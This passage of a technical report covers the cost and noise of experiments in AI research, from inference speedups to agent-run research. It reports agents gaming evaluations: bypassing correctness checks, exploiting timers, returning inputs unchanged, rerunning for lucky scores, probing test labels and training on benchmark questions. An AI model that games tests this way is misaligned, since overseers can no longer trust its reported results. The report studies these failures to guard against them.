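But a small change in loss might still affect performance on long tasks, and checking this requires a noisy agent benchmark. Ruling out a 1-point drop on SWE-bench Verified takes roughly as many attempts as detecting a 1-point gain, which cost $117,000 in the example above. The quality test may cost thousands of times as much as the speed test, which may cost a few dollars.

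Speculative decoding uses a small model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This saves time because the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per check is

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

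With four guesses per round and an 80% acceptance rate, speculative decoding produces an average of 3.4 tokens per round. If each guess takes 5% as long as a step of the large model, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, so generation is 2.8 times as fast. With a 50% acceptance rate, it is only 1.6 times as fast. Engineers can measure the acceptance rate and speed within minutes on a few hundred prompts, but the prompts need to resemble those of real users, because some kinds of text are easier to guess than others.

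Standard speculative decoding uses two rules to give every token the same probability, apart from rounding, as the large model would alone. If the large model gives a guessed token probability p and the small model gave it q, the program accepts the guess with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Some variants accept guesses more freely to gain speed. These are approximate, so they need the same quality checks as quantization.

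### What a test on one machine misses

Conditions on the fleet that serves an AI company's users differ from those of a simple speed test, and the number of simultaneous conversations matters a great deal. Speculative decoding works well when the chip has spare computing capacity. If the chip is already computing at full speed, checking five positions takes about five times as much work as generating one token. In the 80% example, that work produces only 3.4 tokens, so the chip serves about a third fewer tokens than it would without speculative decoding.

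Quantization also helps less under load or with long texts. To generate each token, the chip has to read both the weights and the attention values stored for every earlier token. In an 8-billion-parameter model, these values typically take up about 0.13 megabytes per token, and they stay that size if the company quantizes only the weights.

| Situation | Data read per step, 16-bit weights | Data read per step, 8-bit weights | Maximum speedup |
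|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation of 4,000 tokens | 16.5 GB | 8.5 GB | 1.9-fold |
| One conversation of 128,000 tokens | 33 GB | 25 GB | 1.3-fold |
| 100 conversations of 4,000 tokens | 68 GB | 60 GB | 1.1-fold |

A test with one short conversation would suggest that quantization nearly doubles the speed, but a busy server would gain about 13%. The smaller weights also free 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 15 more of the shorter conversations, and a speed test doesn't measure this benefit.

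A simple speed test can also understate the benefit of a speedup. In a basic queueing model with random arrivals, the average response time is the processing time divided by the share of time the machine is free. If a request takes one second to process and the machine is busy 90% of the time, the average response time is ten seconds. A machine that works 10% faster needs 0.91 seconds per request and is busy 82% of the time, so the average response time falls to five seconds. Real servers handle many requests together, so the numbers would differ, but a small speedup can still reduce response times a lot when demand is high.

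Fleets also contain several kinds of chip. Chen and colleagues tuned their kernels on B200s, with texts of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, and timed how long the chips took to process prompts, not to generate answers. Engineers would have to repeat the test for other chips and workloads. Before a change reaches everyone, a company can replay recorded traffic on a few machines and then try the change on a small share of real requests. These steps probably extend the turnaround from hours to days or weeks, mostly because engineers have to wait for enough varied traffic.

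### AlphaEvolve in Google's systems

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how Google tested the results in its own systems.

One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should receive each new job. A poor choice can fill a machine's memory and leave some of its processor capacity unusable. Google scored AlphaEvolve's rules in a simulator based on past workloads, then checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. The rule only ranks machines that can run the job, so it can't choose an unsuitable one. After Google introduced the rule across its fleet, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's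 computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also improved a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. It changed how the kernel divides the work into smaller blocks, which doesn't affect the mathematics. Google collected the sizes of real calculations from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for the final test. The kernel became 23% faster on average, but Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that this kernel had accounted for about 5% of it. The search took days. Such work usually takes months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

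AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32% faster for a model that Google serves on GPUs. The automatic test compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. The experts' check may have taken longer than the tests that guided the search.

Google has since used the system more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, work that had previously taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20% less extra data to storage, and Google now uses it regularly in designing its AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The announcement does not describe the tests behind these results, so they are harder to judge than the earlier ones. Google opened the system to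 all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Why systems problems suit automated search

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the performance of computer systems is especially well suited to this kind of search. A program can measure whether a new version is faster or cheaper, and checking that the system still works correctly is usually easy. The code that needs changing is often short, and simulators make each test cheap. Cheng and colleagues tried 11 problems, mostly with an open-source program that works like AlphaEvolve. These are some of the results.

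| Problem | Result | Search time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread parts of a model across GPUs | Same balance, five times as fast as a leading lab's code | 5 hours | Under $10 |
| Reorder database rows so that prompts share more text | Similar sharing, three times as fast | 1 hour | Under $7 |
| Place models on GPUs around the world | 18.5% cheaper than the published method | 40 minutes | Up to $5 |
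| Use cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any time | 7% more savings than the best published method | 5 hours | Under $20 |
| Move data between clouds | Matched the best published method | 1 hour | Up to $5 |
| Compress a model's weights | Similar size, 14.2% worse perplexity | 12 hours | Up to $20 |

The model in the first problem has many parts called experts and uses only a few for each token. When demand for the experts changes, a program has to redistribute them across the GPUs. A public version of this program took 540 milliseconds, and an unpublished version from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. The search found one that took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. That is about five times as fast as the lab's version, but a summary table in the paper lists a twofold speedup without explaining the difference. Both figures cover only the balancing program,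 and the gain for the whole serving system would be much smaller.

The weight compression failure is the closest of these cases to a test of quantization. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a 14.2% increase means that loss rose by about 0.13, more than ten times the 0.01 reduction a pretraining researcher might hope to get from a good idea.

The search times leave out the hours or days people spent describing the problem and building the test. The students who ran the case studies also used different settings, which makes the results hard to compare. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by running three search programs on ten problems, with the same number of steps and three repeats. The speedup on the first problem was now 13-fold, but the search found no improvement for moving data between clouds. The outcome sometimes depended on the search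 program. On the problem of using unreliable cloud machines, the human-designed method had a cost score of 101.7. With GPT-5, the three programs averaged 99.1, 107.2 and 112.7, so only one beat it.

Cheng and colleagues list three conditions for success. The change should affect a small, separate piece of code, because the models they used struggled with changes to many parts of a system. The test must reliably show which version is better, since a search may exploit flaws in its speed test or fit the solution too closely to a narrow set of workloads. Each test must also be fast and cheap, because a search may need hundreds or thousands of them.

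This last condition excludes much of the research described earlier. The search for a better balancing program took 300 steps in five hours, or one minute per step. Running 300 steps in sequence would take 25 days if each step were the two-hour RL test from the Athanor campaign, and over four months if each were the ten-hour pretraining run on a 1-billion-parameter model. Running tests in parallel would save time, but with the drawbacks already described.

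### The four kinds of research compared

The completed table converts GPU-hours to dollars at $2.50 an hour. The ranges are rough and leave out labour.

| Kind of research | Cost of a run | Cost of a decision | Turnaround | Noise | Distance from proxy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $10 to $800 for small tests, $20,000 or more for confirmation | $500 to $15,000 for a data filter, $50,000 or more for an architecture | 1 day to several weeks | 0.004 to 0.008 in loss, up to 2 points on benchmarks | 50-fold to several thousand-fold in compute |
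| Reinforcement-learning post-training | $25 to $400 for small models, $9,000 to $290,000 for long runs | $100 for a large effect, $13,000 for 5 points on a small model, up to $580,000 for long tasks | 2 hours to more than 2 weeks | About 5 points between small runs, 0.02 in the ceiling of long ones | Two- to threefold in compute within a run, uncertain across models and tasks |
| Scaffolding | $20 to $2,200 for one pass | $3,000 for 6 points, $29,000 for 2 points | 1 hour to 2 days | 0.7 to 1.8 points per pass over 500 tasks | No gap in model size, but real tasks may differ and the next model may need less help |
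| Inference efficiency | Under $10 | Under $100 for an exact change, up to $100,000 or more if quality might fall slightly | Minutes to hours, or days to weeks with a fleet trial | About 1% in timing, plus benchmark noise for approximate changes | From one machine to a fleet with varied load, text lengths and chips |

Exact speedups, including those for training code, take the fewest resources to test. They don't change the code's results, so they need no benchmark of the model's abilities, and an agent can test dozens in a day. The benefits are often small, but they apply to every calculation that uses the code. Faster inference also lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips.

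The cost of a test can depend more on the size of the expected gain than on the kind of research. Confirming a scaffolding change that adds 10 points costs much less than testing a new architecture, but confirming one that adds a single point can cost more than twice as much as the architecture test. A team with little compute can test many more ideas if it looks for large effects, or for specific faults that it can count directly, as the Athanor agents did with repetitive answers.

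## How cheap tests give wrong answers, and how to guard against it

A cheap test can make a worthless idea look good in four ways. The result may be luck. A researcher who tries many ideas and keeps the top scorer may be keeping the luckiest one. A search that reuses one benchmark can find changes that help only on that benchmark's questions. And an idea may work in the small model the team tested it on but not in the larger one the company wants to improve. Repeating a run with new seeds exposes luck, but not overfitting to a benchmark or gains that disappear in larger models, so a team needs more than one kind of check.

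### How many positive results are real

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work. Its tests detect 80% of the ideas that work (the test's power), and 5% of the worthless ideas pass by luck. The company gets 40 true positives and about 48 false ones, so only 46% of its positive results are real. If just 10 of the ideas work, only 14% of the positive results are real.

| Ideas that work, out of 1,000 | Real positives | False positives | Share real | Share real after a second test |
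|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 98% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 2% | 20% |

For the last column, the company repeats the test with new seeds for every idea that passed. When 10 ideas work, it repeats only 58 of the 1,000 tests, though the second test also rejects a fifth of the good ideas that passed the first. Using a stricter threshold from the start takes more runs. To let only 0.1% of worthless ideas pass, the company would have to raise the 1.96 in the earlier formula for seeds to 3.29, which requires 2.2 times as many seeds for every idea.

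Weak tests make the problem worse. If the company uses too few seeds and detects only 20% of the ideas that work, the 46% in the example falls to 17%.

Automation alone does not change these percentages, because testing ten times as many ideas of the same quality produces ten times as many true and false positives. But agents that have used up the most promising ideas will move on to worse ones, and a larger share of the positives will be false. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If none were true, a 5% significance threshold would still produce about 100 apparent discoveries. The paper recommends adjusting the threshold after each test to limit the fraction of reported findings that are false.

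### Picking the best of many results

If a researcher tests 100 worthless ideas once each, the best result will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The table shows how large this gap is for the kinds of noise described earlier, assuming the researcher knows the unchanged version's average score precisely.

| Worthless ideas tested | Best result, in standard deviations | Pretraining loss (noise 0.008) | Coding-agent score (noise 1.5 points) | Small RL run (noise 5 points) |
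|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.012 better | 2.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.020 better | 3.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.026 better | 4.9 points | 16.2 points |

By this calculation, the luckiest of 100 worthless pretraining ideas looks better than a real idea that saves 10% of the compute, a saving equivalent to lowering the loss by about 0.015. The threshold for accepting an idea therefore has to rise with the number of ideas tested, but only slowly. Choosing the best of K results inflates the result, on average, by at most the noise times √(2 ln K). *Winning by Peeking* (2026) points out that the inflation is smaller when the candidates resemble each other or share test questions.

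Selection also exaggerates real gains. If the true effects of a set of ideas follow a bell curve around zero, the best estimate for any one of them is

expected gain = measured gain × spread² ÷ (spread² + noise²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true effects. With a spread of 1 point and noise of 1.5, a change that seems to add 4 points probably adds about 1.2.

Agents can search through ways of analysing a result as well as through ideas. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested this with 11 language models on 240 experiments from which the true effect had been removed. Each model tried ten rounds of statistical adjustments and saw the result after each one. The models reported a significant effect in 9.6 to 12.5% of the experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When each model had to commit to its analysis before seeing the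 next batch of data, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent used in a company's product tests sometimes suggested dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Analysts used to have time for only a limited number of such comparisons, but an agent can make more with almost no effort. Agents have also rerun an unchanged program until it got a lucky score on InnovationEval, a research benchmark.

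### Overfitting a test by using it repeatedly

Even without noise between runs, a fixed set of questions favours some versions by chance. When an agent uses the scores to decide what to try next, its later ideas become tailored to those questions. Retesting on the same questions won't reveal this, however many seeds the agent uses.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated search accepted changes that didn't help. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program, and every round used the same evaluation set. Under some common acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on 50,000 examples kept out of the search.

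The paper's own method accepted no false improvements. The agent learns only which change, if any, was accepted, and the method requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. How much it requires depends on the number of rounds and on how many different sequences of decisions could have led to the current point. Suppose the evaluation set has 10,000 tasks and two versions give different results on 10% of them. By the paper's formula, the smallest gain the method can reliably detect is about 1.2 points in the first round and about 3.1 points after 100 rounds and five accepted changes.

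Ordinary searches may overfit less than this suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents searched for better models on eight datasets. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description, without seeing the validation data (the examples used to choose between versions). A description that short can't capture the quirks of thousands of validation examples. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was over 10% better than the hidden score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short description.

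Test size probably explains part of the difference between studies. Most validation sets in that study had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. With a score near 50%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 questions but 9 points for 30. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing final entries by hidden test score instead of validation score would have raised agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is also luck, because choosing by test score favours entries that happened to do well on the test.

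### Reasoning gains that shrank when others checked

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many teams published quick RL recipes that seemed to improve small reasoning models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested them, using the same software for all of them and several seeds. One popular benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Across the models and small benchmarks tested, scores from repeated evaluations of the same finished model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Switching to a different computer cluster changed one model's average score by up to 8 points.

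When re-tested, most RL versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model did not improve significantly on it. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the re-test its first model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. Two other models improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting. DeepScaleR improved on both exams, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. RL also clearly improved models that had only been pretrained, so the re-test is evidence against particular recipes, not against RL in general.

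This noise came from generating the answers, so averaging ten evaluations reduces it without any new training. Reducing noise between training runs takes more compute, but the amount of noise varies a lot. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points between RL runs on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 or less at 32 billion. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes 4 seeds per version, instead of the 99 that Verma's noisier runs needed.

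Under-reporting the original model's score can also make training look more effective than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers and found this problem in most of them. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the original under a proper evaluation. Better prompts or a more forgiving program for extracting answers would have produced much of the claimed improvement without training.

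One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), was itself a warning about misleading gains. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

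Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%, for an overall score of 49.4%. Training raised the share with code above 90%, possibly because the way GRPO limits the size of each update can strengthen the model's existing habits. But if both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, using code every time would have added only 11.5 points, so something else must account for the rest of the effect.

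The starting score is a likely explanation. With better evaluation settings, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points higher than the 49.4% above. Against that baseline, the model trained on random rewards gained only about 6.5 points, though its score might also have been higher with those settings.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises evidence that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model, only 5 billion tokens apart, on identical rollouts and random rewards and got different results, so the effect can depend on the stage of pretraining as well as the model family. In either case, running more seeds on the same Qwen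 model would have confirmed the gain without revealing that it had little to do with the rewards.

### Architecture and training-speed claims

Earlier research found similar problems in pretraining. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) re-tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase, and many brought no improvement. *No Train No Gain* (2023) re-examined algorithms meant to make Transformer training more efficient. The poorly tuned AdamW baselines described earlier are a more recent example.

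Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Narang's exercise with 19 newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with the same data and settings, then averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Six modifications looked significantly better than the baseline. But with 19 tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. After Zhao and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction), two modifications still passed. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

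The other, Softpick, is also less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from only three baseline runs and treated that estimate as exact. When they compared three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs, a difference as large as the one they found had a 0.53% probability of arising by chance. Multiplying by 19 to account for the number of tests raises this to 10%.

But the correction may also have rejected changes that work. Seven promising modifications, most of which had failed the corrected test, finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, more than four times the noise at the smaller size. All seven gains are measured against a single baseline run, which may have scored low by chance. Still, the small test seems to have been better at finding changes that help than at ranking them, since the order of the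 seven changed between the two sizes.

Loss was a poor proxy for how some of the changes affected benchmark scores. One kind of attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. A search that scored ideas by loss would have greatly underestimated the harm.

### Speedups from flawed tests

Tests of kernel speed have little random noise, so most false results come from flaws in the test. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI system could make operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. Outsiders could not confirm this. The company then admitted that the system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

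Sakana's researchers later published a more careful analysis, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025). They found that a newer version of the system made kernels 3.13 times as fast on average on KernelBench, a common set of kernel-writing tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded flawed tasks.

Other researchers have found similar tricks. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an 18-fold speedup that came entirely from moving work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer didn't measure. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, 14.5% of all submissions. The most common trick was calculating with fewer bits than the task required.

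A slow baseline can inflate speedups, as cheating can. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed KernelBench by turning on a faster mode of matrix multiplication in PyTorch, which takes one line of code, and by checking each kernel on hidden inputs. With both changes, the speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from an average of 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times.

The hidden inputs exposed some blatant shortcuts. For example, one task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but all the original test numbers were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and it passed the original test with a 374-fold speedup. But on tasks that combine several operations, the weak baseline mattered far more. Turning on the faster mode cut the average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only a little further, to 0.85.

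These models had no chance to measure a kernel and improve it, so the results don't show what a longer search can achieve. Nvidia's week-long search, described earlier, did beat expert-written kernels in some settings.

### What the safeguards cost

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a training recipe, running each once on the 1-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. At 83 GPU-hours a run, the search costs about $21,000. Five of the changes each lower the loss by 0.022, and the other 95 have no effect. The team compares each result with the average of five baseline runs. If the noise is 0.008 and the team accepts changes that beat this average by at least about 0.014, it accepts four of the good changes and about five that have no effect.

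| Safeguard | Work required | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the noise first | Five baseline runs | $1,000 | Differences too small to trust |
| Tune the baseline equally | Nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay | $1,900 | Gains over a weak baseline |
| Repeat the winners with new seeds | Two new runs for each of nine winners and the baseline | $4,200 | Luck and selection |
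| Hold out a hidden test | Five days to write new questions, plus evaluation | $5,000 | Overfitting |
| Change the model family | Two days of programming, nine tuning runs, and two runs for each of four finalists and the baseline | $6,000 | Gains specific to one model |
| Confirm at one larger scale | One run at 4 billion parameters for each finalist and the baseline | $16,700 | Gains that shrink or fail with scale |

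Together these checks cost about $35,000, more than the search itself. They take about three days to run if enough chips are free and each stage waits for the one before. The tuning should come before the noise measurement, so that the five baseline runs use the best settings. If a new idea needs its own settings, tuning them costs another $1,900.

Measuring the noise takes little compute and prevents a lot of wasted analysis. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found only after varying the seed that it had been reporting differences too small for its experiments to detect. Even with five runs, the noise estimate is uncertain by about a third.

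An agent can run the first checks automatically. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that measures the noise before it credits any improvement, then reruns the best version with new seeds and reports the average of those runs instead of the original lucky score. In the example, this step would usually remove all the false winners and keep three or four of the good changes.

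A hidden test works only if the agent cannot learn from it. The team can save most of the $5,000 by setting aside part of an existing test before the search starts. The hidden test should be large, and the agent should receive no individual scores from it. For kernels, the equivalent is a set of unusual inputs and a timer that the generated code can't alter.

A single pair of larger runs can't measure a small gain precisely, because the noise in the difference between them is about 0.011, half the gain the team hopes to see. But it is enough to reveal a failure like HybridNorm's, or a large gain that has turned into a loss.

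### When false positives do little harm

False positives from cheap tests arguably matter little as long as the team can afford to check them. This is mostly true in the example, where repeating the five false winners costs about $2,100, a tenth of the cost of the search. A looser first test may even be better, because the team never gets a second look at a good idea it has rejected. Letting through 20% of the worthless changes instead of 5% would keep 95% of the good ones, and the extra repeats would cost about $6,200.

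The experiment by Sun and colleagues gives this argument some support. Their strict method ended within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives, so the alternatives lost little by accepting some false improvements. A worthless change to a small classification program does little damage, and later rounds can replace it.

The argument fails when confirmation is expensive. Checking five false positives with one run each at 10 billion parameters costs about $104,000, five times as much as the search. If confirmation takes an RL run as long as Alibaba's on Qwen 3.8, it costs about $1.5 million. The argument also fails when good ideas are very rare. If one idea in 1,000 works, the team has to check about 60 false positives for every real one.

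A more serious problem is a confirming test that has the same fault as the first test. Rerunning with new seeds would have confirmed the gain from random rewards on Qwen, and a second timing run would have confirmed the 374-fold speedup. An agent that builds its next experiments on such a result can use most of its compute refining an improvement that doesn't exist.

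## What automated researchers achieve when experiments are cheap and scored

In 2026, several teams gave agents research problems that a program could score, with tests that took from five minutes to a few hours on one GPU. Agents now match or beat human experts on some of these problems. But in some comparisons the agents had far more attempts than the humans, and only some improvements have carried over to other data or larger models.

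### Five-minute training runs

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch. It lets a coding agent edit the code that trains a small language model, run it, and keep the changes that help. According to a post on Garry's List, every run lasts five minutes whatever the agent changes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour or 100 overnight. The score is the loss on unseen text, measured per byte so that it doesn't depend on how the model splits the text into tokens.

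Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. At five minutes each on one GPU, 700 runs would take about 58 GPU-hours and cost $150. (They would not quite fit into two days, so some runs must have stopped early or overlapped.)

The 20 successes are weak evidence by themselves, because at a 5% threshold 700 worthless changes would produce about 35 false positives. The speedup on the larger model is better evidence, though it doesn't show which of the changes helped. On average, each contributed about half a percent. The five-minute limit favours changes that help early in training. The ranking of two optimizers can reverse later, so the agent may have rejected changes that would have done better in a longer run.

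Karpathy's experiment had no human comparison, but the NanoGPT speedrun provides one. In this public contest, people try to train a small model like GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best agents, even with hints, recovered only 46% of the speedup humans had achieved. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that agents now approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on such tasks, citing a July 2026 METR study that applied a new measure to the same contest.

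### Half-hour tests of alignment training

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten common failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

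Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, and a method that closed none of the gap on one of them would score zero. This makes it harder to succeed by fitting a single benchmark.

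Chen and colleagues report that the agents tried 44 to 221 methods per failure. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. At half an hour each, the 163 methods for deception took about 80 GPU-hours of training, which would cost $200 at the H100 price used earlier.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas as written and trained each with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On three of them, no human idea both passed the checks on the model's other abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average.

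This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers, because they chose the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct. Another 30 runs were more informative. In these, the agents started from a human idea and could change or abandon it. They did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point, so the human ideas did not seem to contain anything that the agents' own search missed.

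The improvements may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but each of these tests had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to explain by chance.

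A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to score higher by chance, as agents did on InnovationEval. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

### Two-hour tests of learning from a weaker model

An earlier Anthropic project asked how to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model provides. The problem matters for alignment because humans may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and each training run took less than two hours. The score was

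performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, a score of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000 in compute and model use. At the $1,000 a day assumed earlier, two people for a week would cost $14,000 before any compute, so the agents got a much better result for a similar amount of money. But the humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents could combine them or devise their own.

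The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and saw their score on the test data each time. Some trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others changed a single prediction and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Capping submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. The 0.97 may therefore be too high, and results on fresh data are a better measure of what the agents found.

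The agents improved faster and reached a higher final score when each began with a different broad direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. Giving them a list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, because many plausible ideas failed after the agents had already committed compute to them.

### Ten hours to post-train a small model

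*PostTrainBench* gives an agent a wider task. The agent receives a model that has only been pretrained, one H100 and ten hours, and has to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. It gets no starter code or training data. Rank and colleagues paired each of four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 tasks. The GPU time for one task costs at most about $30.

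| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 7.5% |
| Pretrained only, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the paper | 23.2% |
| Official version, after training by its developer | 51.1% |

The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports a higher score for the best agent, 27.9%, and the same 51.1% for the official models. Much of the gain over the pretrained models probably came from teaching them to follow the required format, because worked examples in the prompt produced most of that gain without any training.

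The results varied between benchmarks. Opus 4.6 raised the average score for function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for a software tool, from 1.5% to 75.9%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam it reached 5%, compared with 29.2% for the official models. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage.

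Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent beat the official model. Two were on function calling, where one agent reached 89% with Google's Gemma-3-4B, compared with 67% for the official version. Google had trained its model for many uses, while the agent optimised for this benchmark alone. In the third case, an agent scored 33% on 448 science questions and the official model scored 31%. The sampling error on each score is about 2 points, so this difference could easily be luck.

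An automated judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for cheating, mostly for training on benchmark questions. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, but the judge may have missed some cheating, so the results may still include it.

These agents are several generations old. The Athanor agents, which ran on the newer Opus 5.5, did match the official version of one of the same models. But there were four of them instead of one, and they used about 300 times as many GPU-hours, so Opus 5.5 alone may not explain the improvement.

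### TasteVal: forty GPU-hours against human experts

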